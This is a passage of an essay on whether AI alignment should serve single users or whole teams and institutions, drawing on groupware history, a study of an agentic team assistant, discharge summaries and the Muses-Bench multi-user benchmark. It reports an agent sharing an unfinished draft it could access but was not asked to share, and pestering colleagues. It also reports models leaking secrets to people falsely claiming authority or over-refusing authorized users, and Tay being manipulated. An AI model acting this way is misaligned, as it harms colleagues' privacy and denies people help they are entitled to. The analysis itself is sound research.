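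Grudin describes a meeting scheduler that asked people to rank their meetings by priority. It failed because they did not want to admit publicly that some of their meetings were unimportant. At another company, an employee who reported a "priority problem" to a work-tracking program began to receive automatic requests for progress reports to the chief executive. Employees stopped reporting problems. When the program alerted an administrator to the lack of reports, they wrote software that occasionally opened files and changed the dates, which stopped the alerts. Grudin heard this second story from a colleague, so it is an anecdote, but it shows why a group might prefer to keep some of what it knows out of a computer system. For AI alignment, this means that giving an assistant all the information it needs to respect a team's customs has drawbacks, and the team may reasonably refuse to do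 it.

### The Coordinator

The sharpest argument in CSCW's early years was about a mail program called The Coordinator. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Fernando Flores had designed it around speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that studies what people do by speaking, such as promising or asking. Users marked a message as a request, an offer or a promise, and the program tracked who had committed to do what and by when.

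Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, criticized this approach in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, which she presented in 1993 and published in 1994. She argued that a system that requires people to state their intentions in fixed categories carries an agenda of discipline and control. In conversation, people often leave it open whether a remark is a request or a suggestion, and settle it together as they go. The Coordinator made them declare which they meant at the start, in terms taken from a theory rather than their own work, and kept a record that others could hold against them.

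Winograd replied in the same journal that organizations could not function without shared categories. Once a business is too large for everyone to talk to everyone else, it needs explicit records of who owes what to whom. Bookkeeping is an old and mostly welcome example. He granted that a company could use such records oppressively, but thought this depended on how the company introduced them and whether the people who had to work with the categories helped design them.

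The two positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Suchman did not propose abolishing invoices, and Winograd agreed that being explicit was not enough to make a scheme acceptable. They disagreed about where the burden of proof lies when a designer wants people to classify what they say to each other.

Evidence from actual use of The Coordinator does little to show whether Suchman was right. Grudin describes a site studied by Carasik and Grantham where users complained that the program "doesn't fit the way we work" and kept using it mainly because management urged them to. One user threw the software and its manuals out of his office, and the group gave it up after six weeks. Grudin reported in 1988 that Carasik and Grantham attributed the rejection largely to the effort of learning the program, which makes the case weaker support for Suchman than the users' complaint suggests.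 Grudin thought structured mail might do well in autocratic organizations, though success there would not have reassured Suchman.

Mark Ackerman's *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW* (2000) describes the difficulty in its most general form, as a gap between what designers know they must support socially and what they can support technically. People tell one colleague something they would keep from another, and change their minds as the situation changes, while software needs rules. Ackerman's main example was the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a proposed web standard under which people would state in advance which sites could have which personal data. A system with enough settings to capture real preferences would be too laborious to use, and a simpler one would get them wrong. Ackerman thought the gap might be permanent, and that CSCW should study it and find tolerable approximations.

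### The calendars that people adopted after all

The meeting scheduler did better than Grudin expected. As late as 1994 he cited an internet poll in which respondents named it both the most widely available groupware application and the least useful. Around the same time, he and Leysia Palen began to study companies where it had become popular, including Sun Microsystems and Microsoft. In *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software* (2002), Palen and Grudin reported that employees had adopted shared calendars without management ordering them to. The software had become easier to use and worked with email, and networks reached nearly everyone. It also offered features that individuals wanted for themselves, such as reminders and a quick way to accept an invitation. Once enough people kept calendars, they expected their colleagues to do the same.

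The 1988 paper was therefore wrong about what would happen to its main example, but its explanation has held up better. Grudin had written that the best remedy was to ensure that everyone benefits directly and to minimize the extra work, which is more or less what happened. He had also thought that people might keep calendars if they saw a large benefit to the group. He gave less weight to pressure from colleagues, which turned out to achieve much of what he had assumed only management could.

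If a product's failure is taken to show that the work fell on the wrong people, and its success to show that the designers fixed this, then no outcome counts against the theory. To test it, someone would have to measure the work and the benefit separately from adoption. A counterexample would be a product that people chose freely even though it continued to burden most of them more than it helped them, and social pressure makes this quite possible. The calendars do show that an unfair division of work can be a passing feature of an immature product. Finding that an AI assistant burdens the user's colleagues this year therefore does not show that assistants must always do so.

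### An AI agent joins the team

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to Orlikowski's study. A large technology company put an AI agent, which the researchers call Team Agent, into the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams. It could act without a request, summarizing a discussion, filing a bug, proposing a meeting or sending someone a private message about their tone. Over five months it produced more than 11,000 responses. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. Eleven were software engineers, and the interviewees had used the agent for between one week and five months.

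Many of the complaints concern work that the agent created for other people. In one team it went through shared documents overnight and left comments wherever two versions differed. The next morning developers stopped what they were doing to check the notifications and found that the supposed errors were just earlier drafts. In another team it tagged a vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs. It turned casual brainstorming into documents that, according to one participant, nobody ever opened. When it gave an unhelpful reply to a request for help in a chat, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the problem, so no human replied.

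Suchman's argument also applies to Team Agent. Users of The Coordinator chose the categories for their own messages, but Team Agent classified its users' conversations for them. It treated a chat as a project document and a lively exchange of views as a disagreement that called for a meeting. One participant observed that the colleagues then had to turn down a meeting with each other that neither had wanted.

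Team Agent also illustrates Ackerman's gap. A participant told her team that a poster was coming along well and that she looked forward to showing it to them, and the agent promptly posted the link to her unfinished draft. It had access to the folder but no way to distinguish access from permission to share. The developers had built in one firm barrier, which kept private conversations with the agent out of its work with the group. Some participants complained that this made the agent less useful, because a good project manager quietly takes into account what people tell her in private. Another doubted that any rule would work, since even the engineers could not always tell what they should share widely.

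Team Agent also had real benefits, and one participant called it a "lifesaver." It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, so that a technical lead could approve it. It found a bug in a way that one engineer thought no human would have tried, and it persuaded two people to move a long exchange out of a channel with 1,500 members.

This partly fits Grudin's account. Some people certainly did extra work, but it is hard to say who gained from the overnight comments, because nobody had asked for them. The division between those who chose the system and those who had to live with it seems closer to his account. The agent could send private messages only to people on a list that each team set up, yet one participant did not remember anyone agreeing to receive them, and another felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us." These teams' administrators may have overlooked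 some of their colleagues, much as Grudin's managers had overlooked the people who would have to keep calendars.

The study cannot show how common any of this was. Qadri and colleagues deliberately picked people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, relied on participants' memories, and did not measure time lost or saved. The company was unusually keen on new technology. Some of the coauthors built the agent, though a separate group of researchers ran the interviews and did not share the raw data with the developers. The study is good evidence that these things happen in a product designed for whole teams from the start.

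### Small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria

A very different study, *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026), makes a better case for the single-user framing. It draws on 21 interviews with 27 people (18 in Kenya and nine in Nigeria) from small and medium-sized businesses. All of them already used generative AI at work at least three times a week. Most dealt directly with clients, and 12 owned or had founded their business.

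These workers found drafting fast. A financial consultant said two-hour jobs now took him 30 or 40 minutes. The harder part was turning the draft into something they could defend to a client. A sales and marketing lead got a correct answer with source links that led nowhere, so she had to look for real sources herself. Lawyers received "Americanised" accounts of Kenyan law that missed a case on which a statute's meaning depended. Others rewrote stiff English until it sounded like them. The researchers use "release work" to mean making a draft safe to send by checking it, finding sources that support its claims, and deciding what not to leave to the AI. They treat adapting a draft to local conditions or the sender's voice as a separate practice.

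They distinguish release work from articulation work because one person can do it alone, without coordinating with anyone. The study therefore fits Grudin's pattern poorly. The person who saved time on the draft usually also did the checking, and would have lost a client by skipping it. The exceptions came from larger offices. At one law firm, a librarian checked whether Parliament had changed the legislation, so she did part of the work created by a lawyer's quick draft.

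Defenders of the dyadic framing should welcome this. A user who answers to the people who receive her work has good reason to bring their standards into the exchange, so an assistant that satisfies her will largely satisfy them too. The manager with her status report had no such reason, since her colleagues could hardly go elsewhere. One-user alignment should therefore work best where recipients can refuse bad work and worst where they have to accept it. Grudin similarly thought that people might tolerate voice messages from a superior but would resent them from an equal.

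The evidence is limited and partly out of date. The interviews took place between July and October 2023, when one participant avoided using ChatGPT for current information because its knowledge stopped in September 2021. Models have improved greatly since then, and people probably run into fewer dead links. Abdulhamid and colleagues also interviewed only the people who sent the work, so we don't know whether their clients were as satisfied as the senders supposed.

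### Where groupware and language models differ

Most of the old failures came from requiring people to enter information, such as calendar entries for a scheduler or progress reports for a project tracker. A language model removes much of this work because it can read the emails and documents that people have already written. It can also handle irregular cases, which Ishii and Ohkubo concluded their office system could not handle without AI techniques that nobody had at the time. And because a model can interpret an ordinary message, nobody has to label it as a request. In the Team Agent study, the extra work is instead mostly correcting mistakes, ignoring noise, and moving sensitive conversations to places where the agent cannot see them. A better model might reduce all of this work, whereas no improvement to the 1988 scheduler could have made engineers keep calendars.

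Grudin thought email succeeded because the sender did slightly more work than the reader. An AI assistant that writes the message removes most of the sender's work but leaves the reader with as much as before, or more if messages get longer. If Grudin was right, AI drafting disturbs the balance that made email succeed. Researchers have begun to measure how much this burdens colleagues in practice.

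A more basic objection is that he was writing about groupware, not products like a personal AI assistant. He compared groupware with single-user applications at every step, and on the split between work and benefit he wrote of single-user applications, "The problem does not arise." He knew that such programs could affect other people. He noted that desktop publishing let anyone produce professional-looking documents and could upset the balance of power in an organization. But he considered these effects too indirect, and too dependent on the particular workplace, for developers to address. A chat assistant that helps one manager write one report looks much more like a word processor than a meeting scheduler, so by his account its designers would be right to concentrate on the manager.

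The meeting scheduler needed the engineers' cooperation, so they could make it fail by leaving their calendars blank, and the vendor would eventually notice that nobody was using the feature. The six people who receive a status report from a manager's AI assistant have no such veto. She can keep using the assistant for years whether or not they like the results, and everything its developer sees will suggest that the product is a success. This difference weakens the critique's use of groupware history more than any difference in technology does, but it should also worry the critique's opponents, because the developer may never learn that the recipients are unhappy.

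## In what sense values reside in organizations, workflows and communities

Hospitals send out many documents that the recipients cannot refuse. When a patient goes home, a hospital doctor writes a discharge summary for the patient's family doctor (GP). Relatives, later physicians, insurers and lawyers may also rely on the summary, according to *A systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, which examines the risks discharge letters pose to patient safety.

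Suppose an elderly woman has been in hospital with pneumonia. The illness strained her kidneys, so the doctors stopped ramipril, one of her blood pressure drugs, and want a blood test in a week before anyone restarts it. A tired doctor asks an AI assistant to summarize her stay in half a page. The draft gives the diagnosis, lists the drugs she now takes, and ends with "repeat bloods in one week." The doctor remembers why ramipril is not on the list, finds nothing wrong with the draft, and signs it.

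The GP cannot tell whether ramipril is missing on purpose, and may prescribe it again. The nurse who visits the patient at home doesn't know whether she or the GP's practice is supposed to take the blood. The patient still has half a box of ramipril in her kitchen, and the summary doesn't include an instruction not to take it.

Critics of one-user alignment would say that the assistant satisfied its user but missed a value that resides in the wider system of care. "Resides in" can mean at least three things, and the critics don't need to defend all of them.

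### Constitutive, evidential and causal readings

On the constitutive reading, some values are features of a shared practice. A queue is fair if people take their turn in the order they arrived, which makes sense only where people recognize a queue. A handover is complete if the next person has what she needs to carry on, which depends on how people have divided the work. Whether it is complete therefore depends on more than the doctor alone or the text alone. If the hospital kept charge of this patient's blood pressure drugs for another month, its summary could leave out the reason for stopping ramipril and still be complete.

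On the evidential reading, one participant's requests and ratings do not reveal the value. The doctor asked for half a page and approved the result, but neither the request nor the approval contains any information about the box in the kitchen.

On the causal reading, roles, incentives and checks determine whether a value is realized. Weetman, Spencer and colleagues (2021), in *What makes a "successful" or "unsuccessful" discharge letter?*, note that the United Kingdom has met its targets for sending discharge summaries on time, while the quality of their content still varies. This does not show that the targets caused the poor content. But a hospital that tracks only how quickly it sends summaries gives its doctors little reason to add the sentence about ramipril, and a better model will not change that incentive.

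The critique does not depend on the constitutive reading. Even if every value belongs to some individual, and the doctor, the nurse and the GP all want the patient to recover, the summary still fails, because the doctor's approval gave no information about what the others needed to know. Economists have a general result of this kind in principal-agent theory, which studies how people delegate tasks to one another. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies the theory to AI and points out that delegation can go wrong even when both parties want the same thing, if one knows something that the other does not.

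Even if the constitutive reading were correct, it would not be enough to support the critics' case. A doctor who knew exactly what the nurse, the GP and the patient needed could ask a one-user assistant for it and get a complete handover, even though completeness is a feature of the practice and not of the doctor's mind.

The evidential reading explains how the assistant could miss the problem, while the causal reading explains why the problem might persist. If GPs could send bad summaries back and the hospital counted the returns, the doctor would soon ask for the reasons behind each change of medication, and the same assistant would supply them.

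### The argument, and a test of it

With the constitutive reading set aside, the critics can put their argument in four steps:

1. Roles and shared rules help to fix what counts as a good output.
2. No single participant fully knows or endorses those roles and rules.
3. A model guided by one participant gets only that participant's information about them.
4. So the model can satisfy that participant and still miss the value.

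The conclusion is only that this can happen, so one realistic case is enough to establish it, though not to show how common it is.

The discharge summary supports the claim about roles quite well. Weetman, Dale and colleagues (2020), in *GP perspectives on hospital discharge letters*, interviewed 26 GPs from 13 practices in the West Midlands of England. The GPs considered several items pivotal, including the diagnosis, a follow-up plan, a clinical summary, the investigations, and medication changes with the reasons for them. A GP wants the reasons because her role is to take over the prescribing, and she cannot do that sensibly without knowing whether a drug was stopped for a week or for good. A patient reading the same letter may care more about a plain instruction not to take the tablets than about the reason.

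There is also some evidence that the people who write these letters don't fully know what their readers need. Weetman, Dale and colleagues observe that researchers seldom ask GPs what they think of discharge communication, and according to the systematic review, medical schools often don't teach letter-writing. A hospital doctor could therefore write hundreds of summaries without learning much about how anyone uses them. The professions involved also don't always agree on what a record is for. In *Constructing the 'Dossier Représentatif'*, a study of shared computer records in French hospitals, Schneider and Wagner (1993) draw attention to the different world views of medical and nursing staff.

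The claim about the model's information is too strong. A language model is trained on a great deal of text, probably including advice on discharge letters. A good current model might well explain the missing ramipril without a reminder, unless the half-page limit left no room for the explanation. The premise has to allow for this general knowledge and, as with the manager's status report, for anything other people have written down where the model can read it. The argument then works better for local arrangements, such as who takes blood from patients at home in this town, than for general standards found in any textbook.

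*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports on a study at a Dutch academic hospital that used 292 pairs of summaries from April 2025. Each pair had one version by a physician and one by a language model. Eight clinicians, who did not know which was which, scored them from 1 to 5 on three qualities.

| | Physician's version | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
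| Completeness (median) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Correctness (median) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Total out of 15 (median) | 14 | 14 |
| Trusted by both reviewers | 95.5% | 85.3% |

The model's versions were significantly less complete but significantly more concise than the physicians', and the total scores did not differ. The total gives conciseness and completeness equal weight. That may suit a doctor who wants a short summary, but a GP who has to take over the prescribing might give more weight to completeness, and the physicians' versions would then score higher.

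The study also offers some support for the one-user framing. The differences were small, and the reviewers noticed them from the text alone, without knowing what happened to the patients. They were evidently less willing to trust the model's versions, even though the totals were equal. So judges who see only the text can detect some of what a short summary leaves out, if asked about completeness. However, the study measured clinicians' opinions and did not examine what happened when people had to act on the summaries.

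### Are values always some individual's?

An individualist will object that roles and rules can't determine what is good, because hospitals and workflows have no feelings or desires. On this view, whether handovers are complete matters only if some patient, nurse or doctor cares. Saying that values reside in an organization is then a loose way of describing the values of the people in it.

The critics can concede that interests belong to individuals. A chess player's wish to win is entirely her own, but the rules of chess determine what winning is, and nobody could work out those rules from how much she wants to win. Similarly, the patient's interest in her kidneys is her own, but the division of labor between hospital and GP determines what the summary must contain to protect them. The critics need to claim only that roles and rules help determine what counts as a good output, not that the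 hospital has values of its own.

LaCroix's account shows how far one can go without saying so. It defines the alignment problem as something that can arise whenever a human delegates a task to an AI agent, and it sorts failures along three axes:

- The objectives axis concerns how well the system's formal goal captures what a principal really wants.
- The information axis concerns how well the people involved can observe and check the system.
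- The principals axis concerns whose goals count, and how much those people differ.

LaCroix uses "principal" in an unusually broad sense that includes people a system merely affects, so the GP and the patient count as principals here. A system can fail on one axis without failing on the others. The half-page summary did well on the objectives axis if the doctor is the principal, and badly if the GP is. LaCroix concludes that a system is never simply aligned, and that one should ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. An individualist can accept this, since each principal may be a single person with ordinary preferences.

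Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) are closer to the constitutive reading in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They argue that alignment research has taken a theory of value from economics without saying so. In this theory, values are individuals' preferences, and a rational agent tries to satisfy as many of them as possible. They would rather treat values as things that people construct in particular social and cultural settings, and they recommend that the field learn from anthropology.

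A review of the assumptions in 94 papers on value alignment reports that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 percent did not specify which group of people the values came from. Most of the papers also looked for values in individual interactions rather than in communities.

These figures should be read with caution. Smart and colleagues drew their papers from those citing at least one of four influential works that helped establish preference training, including the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, so it is not surprising that the papers use preferences. The finding about individual and collective values matters most here, but it is also the least reliable. The annotators agreed on that question 61 percent of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.028, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and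 1 means complete agreement. They agreed more on whether a paper relied on preferences or on principles, with a kappa of 0.467.

Other parts of the literature look less individualistic. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 172 articles and defines value alignment as a continuing process that includes balancing conflicting demands from different groups' values. Even if Smart and colleagues are right that many researchers take individualism for granted, that doesn't show individualism is false, because a survey of what researchers assume cannot show where values come from.

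An individualist could also reply that teaching a machine to serve one person is perhaps most of the difficulty, and that serving several people will be fairly easy afterwards. A researcher who fears that powerful AI systems could kill large numbers of people has good reason to think this way. If nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what even one person wants, that problem should be solved before the ones raised by discharge summaries.

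This is a sensible view about priorities, but it assumes that the remaining work is small. Learning what the GP wants may be much like learning what the doctor wants. Deciding whose interests should prevail when they conflict is a separate problem, though, and knowing more about each person does not solve it. The view also gives no reason to judge assistants already in use, such as the hospital's, by one person's satisfaction.

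### Writing the standard into the instructions

If the problem is that the doctor doesn't pass on what other people need, the hospital could tell the model directly. The hospital could instruct every assistant to explain all medication changes, say who will do each follow-up test, and add a plain-language paragraph for the patient. The model would then no longer depend on one participant for its information.

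*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a system like this, built with data from Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five hospitals in London. It uses structured templates to prompt OpenAI's GPT-4 to write two sections of the discharge summary. One is headed "plan and requested actions" to help the person who will receive the requests. The developers used 43 hospital stays to build the system and only nine to test it, so the paper is better evidence that hospitals can do this than that the system works reliably.

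The classic reply is that no set of instructions can specify everything a job requires. Suchman (1983) argues this in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, using an episode from an accounting office she studied in the summer of 1979. The office had a clear procedure for paying suppliers. It filed a copy of each purchase order, waited for the receiving department to report what had arrived, matched both documents with the supplier's invoice, checked the figures and paid.

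The office received an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order, and the purchase order was missing. The receiving department's record showed that all eight items had come, but the office had a record of paying only for items 3 and 8. The supplier said that paying for items 6 and 7 would settle the whole order, but nobody could say what had happened to items 1, 2, 4 and 5.

A clerk and her supervisor searched the supplier's folder, and the clerk went through a pile of problem cases on a shelf. Then she noticed that the invoice for item 8 was only the second page of a longer one. It included $117 in tax, too much for the goods on that page. The missing first page must have listed the other four items, which meant the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told her to call the supplier and offer to pay for items 6 and 7 in exchange for another copy of page one.

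None of these steps appears in the procedure. Suchman argues that the procedure described what the record should look like at the end, and that part of the pair's job was to work out what following it meant in this case. So she does not think they broke the procedure or faked the tidy file they eventually put together. She therefore treats the gap between a procedure and the work of carrying it out as "an irremediable fact," and thinks that trying to close it by adding detail would never end.

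In her 1985 report *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman compares a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveler can match it to what she sees. Likewise, a plan is useful only if the person following it can work out how it applies to her circumstances.

Suchman called her study preliminary, and one episode in one office cannot prove that every procedure is incomplete. The general claim rests more on an argument about rules that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made in 1961. Heath and Luff (2000), in *Documents and professional practice*, begin a chapter on medical records with his explanation of why nobody can write rules that settle every case beforehand. Rule-makers don't know all the facts that will come up, and they haven't fully decided what they are aiming for. For example, a hospital might tell its model to report every "relevant" change in medication.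 Whether a laxative missed for one day counts depends on what the hospital wants from the rule, and the hospital may never have considered that.

The reply is weaker now than it was in 1983, because language models can handle many of the irregular cases that office systems of the time could not. A current model given the supplier's documents might well spot the page number and the odd tax figure. Incomplete instructions therefore no longer show that a machine following them will fail.

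The critics have to add that filling a gap requires access to the circumstances. The clerk could talk to the supplier, consult her supervisor and look through the pile on the shelf. A discharge assistant may have little beyond the doctor's request and the official record, which may leave out much of what the staff know. Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* found that most documents nurses produced for administrative purposes entered the patient's medical record, while most of those they produced in giving care did not, although nurses found the care documents more useful. Hospital records have changed since her study, so the proportions may well differ now. A hospital could also give its assistant more access, but the staff, like the teams in earlier CSCW research, might have reasons to keep some notes to themselves.

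More access would help with the first of Hart's two difficulties, ignorance of facts, but less with the second, uncertainty about aims. When a model treats the laxative as irrelevant, it sets a small piece of hospital policy. If only the doctor reviews that decision, it will tend to follow the doctor's aims, and the one-user problem returns in a milder form.

Written standards can still be useful. Kjeld Schmidt quotes an earlier passage in which Suchman and Eleanor Wynn explain that they want to draw attention to the work of applying procedures, not to criticize the procedures themselves. A template with a heading for requested actions would probably have led the assistant to say who should take the blood. Such a template answers the critique in many of the easy cases, but not in cases its writers did not foresee or had not made up their minds about.

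### When the local standard is unjust

Even if an organization has a standard that a one-user model misses, the standard may not be worth following, because where a value resides doesn't determine whether anyone ought to respect it. Groups can agree on terrible things. A segregated lunch counter, for example, had rules about who sat where, and those rules determined what counted as good service there.

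LaCroix's main example is the software that some police departments use to predict where crime will occur and decide where to send officers. Since nobody can observe future crime, the programs learn from past arrests, which depend heavily on where the police already patrol. A neighborhood with many patrols has many arrests, so the program marks it as high-risk and the department sends more officers. Those officers make more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction.

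LaCroix presents this chiefly as a measurement failure that then reinforces itself. It can also serve as an example of a model that reflects an organization's practice, because the program has learned from the department's own records which areas its officers have treated as needing attention. If sensitivity to local practice were enough for alignment, this program would arguably be aligned. The residents would disagree, and LaCroix notes that they have the least access to any means of correcting it.

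The critics therefore have to be careful with the word "value" in their conclusion. Their argument supports the claim that a model can satisfy its user and still miss a standard other people rely on. To show that the model did something wrong, they need a further moral premise. In the discharge case, that premise is easy to supply because almost everyone thinks patients should not take drugs that might damage their kidneys. In the policing case, the premise counts against the local practice.

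Describing alignment as relative to a principal does not supply this premise either. We can then say that the program suits the department and not the residents, but not that the residents are right. LaCroix answers that alignment is a matter of governance, in which institutions decide whose objectives count and give affected people ways to contest those decisions. This settles who should have a say but does not guarantee a good decision, because a fair vote can still go against a minority.

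LaCroix also overstates how much of the problem is institutional. The paper attributes failures of information to organizational incentives, unequal resources and secrecy rather than technical difficulty. Yet it also describes neural networks so complex that verifying what they do may not be feasible for anyone. A hospital with perfect incentives would still struggle to find out why its model left out the ramipril.

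A group's norms can be unjust, which gives the one-user framing some support. A hospital ward might habitually leave its own mistakes out of discharge summaries because lawyers may read them, and an assistant that learned the ward's customs would leave the mistakes out too. A patient with an assistant that served only her could ask it what the summary fails to explain and what she should raise with her GP. People with little power in a group may be better off with a tool that serves their interests than with one that follows the group's norms.

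But even the patient's assistant would do this better if it knew about the custom. With only her questions and the letter, it might take a clean account of her stay at face value. Knowing how a ward really writes its summaries helps both people who want to follow the custom and people who want to challenge it, so the evidential part of the critique still applies when the local standard is bad.

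## When one assistant involves several people

If the hospital doctor, the visiting nurse and the GP all used the same assistant, the nurse could ask it who is supposed to take the blood, and the GP could ask why ramipril is missing. The assistant would no longer rely on the doctor alone to learn what a complete summary needs. So an obvious way to fix the one-user, one-model framing is to give the assistant more users and tell it what each may see and decide.

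The doctor, the nurse and the GP would then be co-users, people who operate the same assistant, for instance through a shared account or a group chat. The patient would still be a non-user, even though the summary is about her. A co-user is not a principal on every matter. For example, an engineer who asks a shared assistant for her colleagues' salaries has no authority over that information.

### Weighing two people's wishes

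Under Yang and colleagues' objective, an assistant with several users picks the permitted action with the highest weighted sum of the users' utilities. Suppose an engineer and his manager share an assistant that has time for only one job tonight. It can either test the engineer's code (action A) or prepare the manager's client presentation (action B).

| | Worth to engineer | Worth to manager | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
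|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Action B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6.8 |

Weighting the engineer and the manager equally favors the engineer's job. The choice switches to the manager's job once the manager's weight passes 0.6, for example when the engineer's weight is 0.3 and the manager's is 0.7. Neither person's preferences determine what the weights should be.

Yang and colleagues also include a precedence rule that can override the sum. Under this rule, the assistant may not satisfy a lower-ranking user at the expense of a conflicting request from a higher-ranking one. If the manager has precedence, the assistant prepares her presentation, even if testing the code would be worth 1,000 to the engineer.

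The formal precursor of this objective appears in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which extends the assistance game from one human to any number, each with a private reward. The robot maximizes a "social welfare function," a rule for combining those rewards. One rule adds them up. Another scores each action by the lowest reward anyone gets from it, which would leave our two jobs tied at 4.

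When an assistant serves several people, it pursues their combined reward while each person pursues her own, so people have a reason to mislead it. That reason is absent with one person, because she and the assistant want the same thing. Under equal weights, the manager can win by claiming that her presentation is worth 11 to her, which raises its total to 7.5. The assistant could remove this incentive by asking only which job each person prefers, but then these two would be deadlocked.

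Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to the case where people's signals to the robot have little effect of their own. When more than two outcomes are possible, any rule that chooses among them without randomness and never rewards strategic behavior must let one person decide.

A follow-up from later that year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), looks for a way around the theorem. If the robot learns from work that people do for their own benefit, anyone who misleads it gets a worse result from that work. In the paper's example, three people vote on three options. When the vote has no direct effect on the voter, a third of the possible preferences allow manipulation. When the direct effect matters as much as what the robot does, only a ninth do.

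This suggests that an assistant would be harder to manipulate if it learned from documents people write for their own purposes than if it polled them. Fickinger and colleagues contrast such learning with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day. They knew they were training it and had little to lose by pretending. But even when preferences are honest, a person has to choose the welfare function that combines them.

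### Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, which simulates three office scenarios, and tested 26 current models on it. Every simulated user has a job and an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive.

In the instruction scenario, several users make requests that may conflict. The model must first choose which requests to accept, given the company's overall objective and the users' ranks. The $F_1$ score for this choice is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the sum of the number the model accepted and the number it should have accepted. If it should have accepted five requests and it accepts four, three of them correctly, it scores 6/9, or about 67 percent. A separate test checks whether the model's answers meet simple requirements in the accepted requests, such as a word limit.

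In the access scenario, the model guards a confidential item, such as a salary database, and has a list of people who may see it. Others try to gain access, sometimes by falsely claiming authority or pleading urgency. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized users who learn nothing secret, and the utility score is the share of authorized users who get what they ask for.

The last scenario is arranging a meeting, the task that troubled office software in the 1980s. The model has to find a time that suits every required participant, and in half the cases the participants reveal their availability only when asked.

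These are the percentage scores for some of the newest models in the test:

| Model | Choosing requests ($F_1$) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 |
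| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 69.5 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 |

GLM-5.3 was the best model at scheduling meetings, with a score of 80.1 percent. It scored 85.2 percent when everyone gave their availability at the start and 75.0 percent when it had to ask. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret to the wrong person, but it failed to share secrets with about 40 percent of the people entitled to them. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, so passing a short test is weak evidence of how a model will behave under sustained pressure.

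Models also carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2 to 91.2 percent for GLM-5.3, from 94.2 to 86.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 92.4 to 82.0 for Qwen3.5-397B. Some older models did much worse, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 86 to 62.

### What happens when the other users leave

To check whether training for one user leaves models unable to handle several, Yang and colleagues reran the same situations on four mostly older models with only one person talking to the assistant. In the meeting scenario, that person was an organizer who answered from everybody's calendars. Each cell below gives the score with several people, then with one.

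| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out instructions (conflict cases) | 73.6 → 66.5 | 77.3 → 77.7 | 49.7 → 55.5 | 60.2 → 71.2 |
| Privacy | 78.3 → 89.6 | 100.0 → 68.1 | 98.2 → 94.0 | 96.9 → 88.5 |
| Utility | 97.4 → 100.0 | 60.3 → 99.5 | 55.1 → 63.4 | 89.6 → 98.8 |
| Meetings (availability given at the start) | 66.4 → 89.7 | 63.0 → 94.4 | 50.0 → 76.9 | 68.9 → 90.3 |

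For instructions, removing the lower-ranking users helped the two weaker models, made no real difference to GPT-5.2 and hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5. The drop in accuracy when users conflict is also weaker evidence for the critique than it looks, because some of it seems to come from harder tasks. Working for one person at a time, with no conflict to resolve, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3 percent on tasks from the cases where users agreed but only 66.5 percent on tasks from the cases where they conflicted.

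Three of the four models leaked more private information when they were alone with the attacker, which counts against the critique. Yang and colleagues think the presence of legitimate users acts as a reminder of the policy for these models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked more when legitimate users were present. But all four models served authorized users better when no one else was present, by 39 points in GPT-5.2's case. The presence of attackers evidently made the models refuse people they should have helped.

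Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about privacy. In *MuPPET*, they find that models leak substantially more private information in group conversations than one-to-one tests suggest, and that existing defenses give only partial protection and make the assistant less useful. This is probably compatible with the Muses-Bench finding, because the assistant there answers each user separately. In a group chat every member sees every answer, so each answer has to be suitable for all of them.

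The critics' best evidence comes from the meeting scenario. With one organizer, success rose by 15 to 32 points for every model, whether or not the assistant had all the information at the start. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. But some of the difficulty may come from using another language model to simulate the people. When the researchers substituted a weaker one, success fell by 3 to 28 points. Real colleagues might be easier or harder to schedule than the simulated ones.

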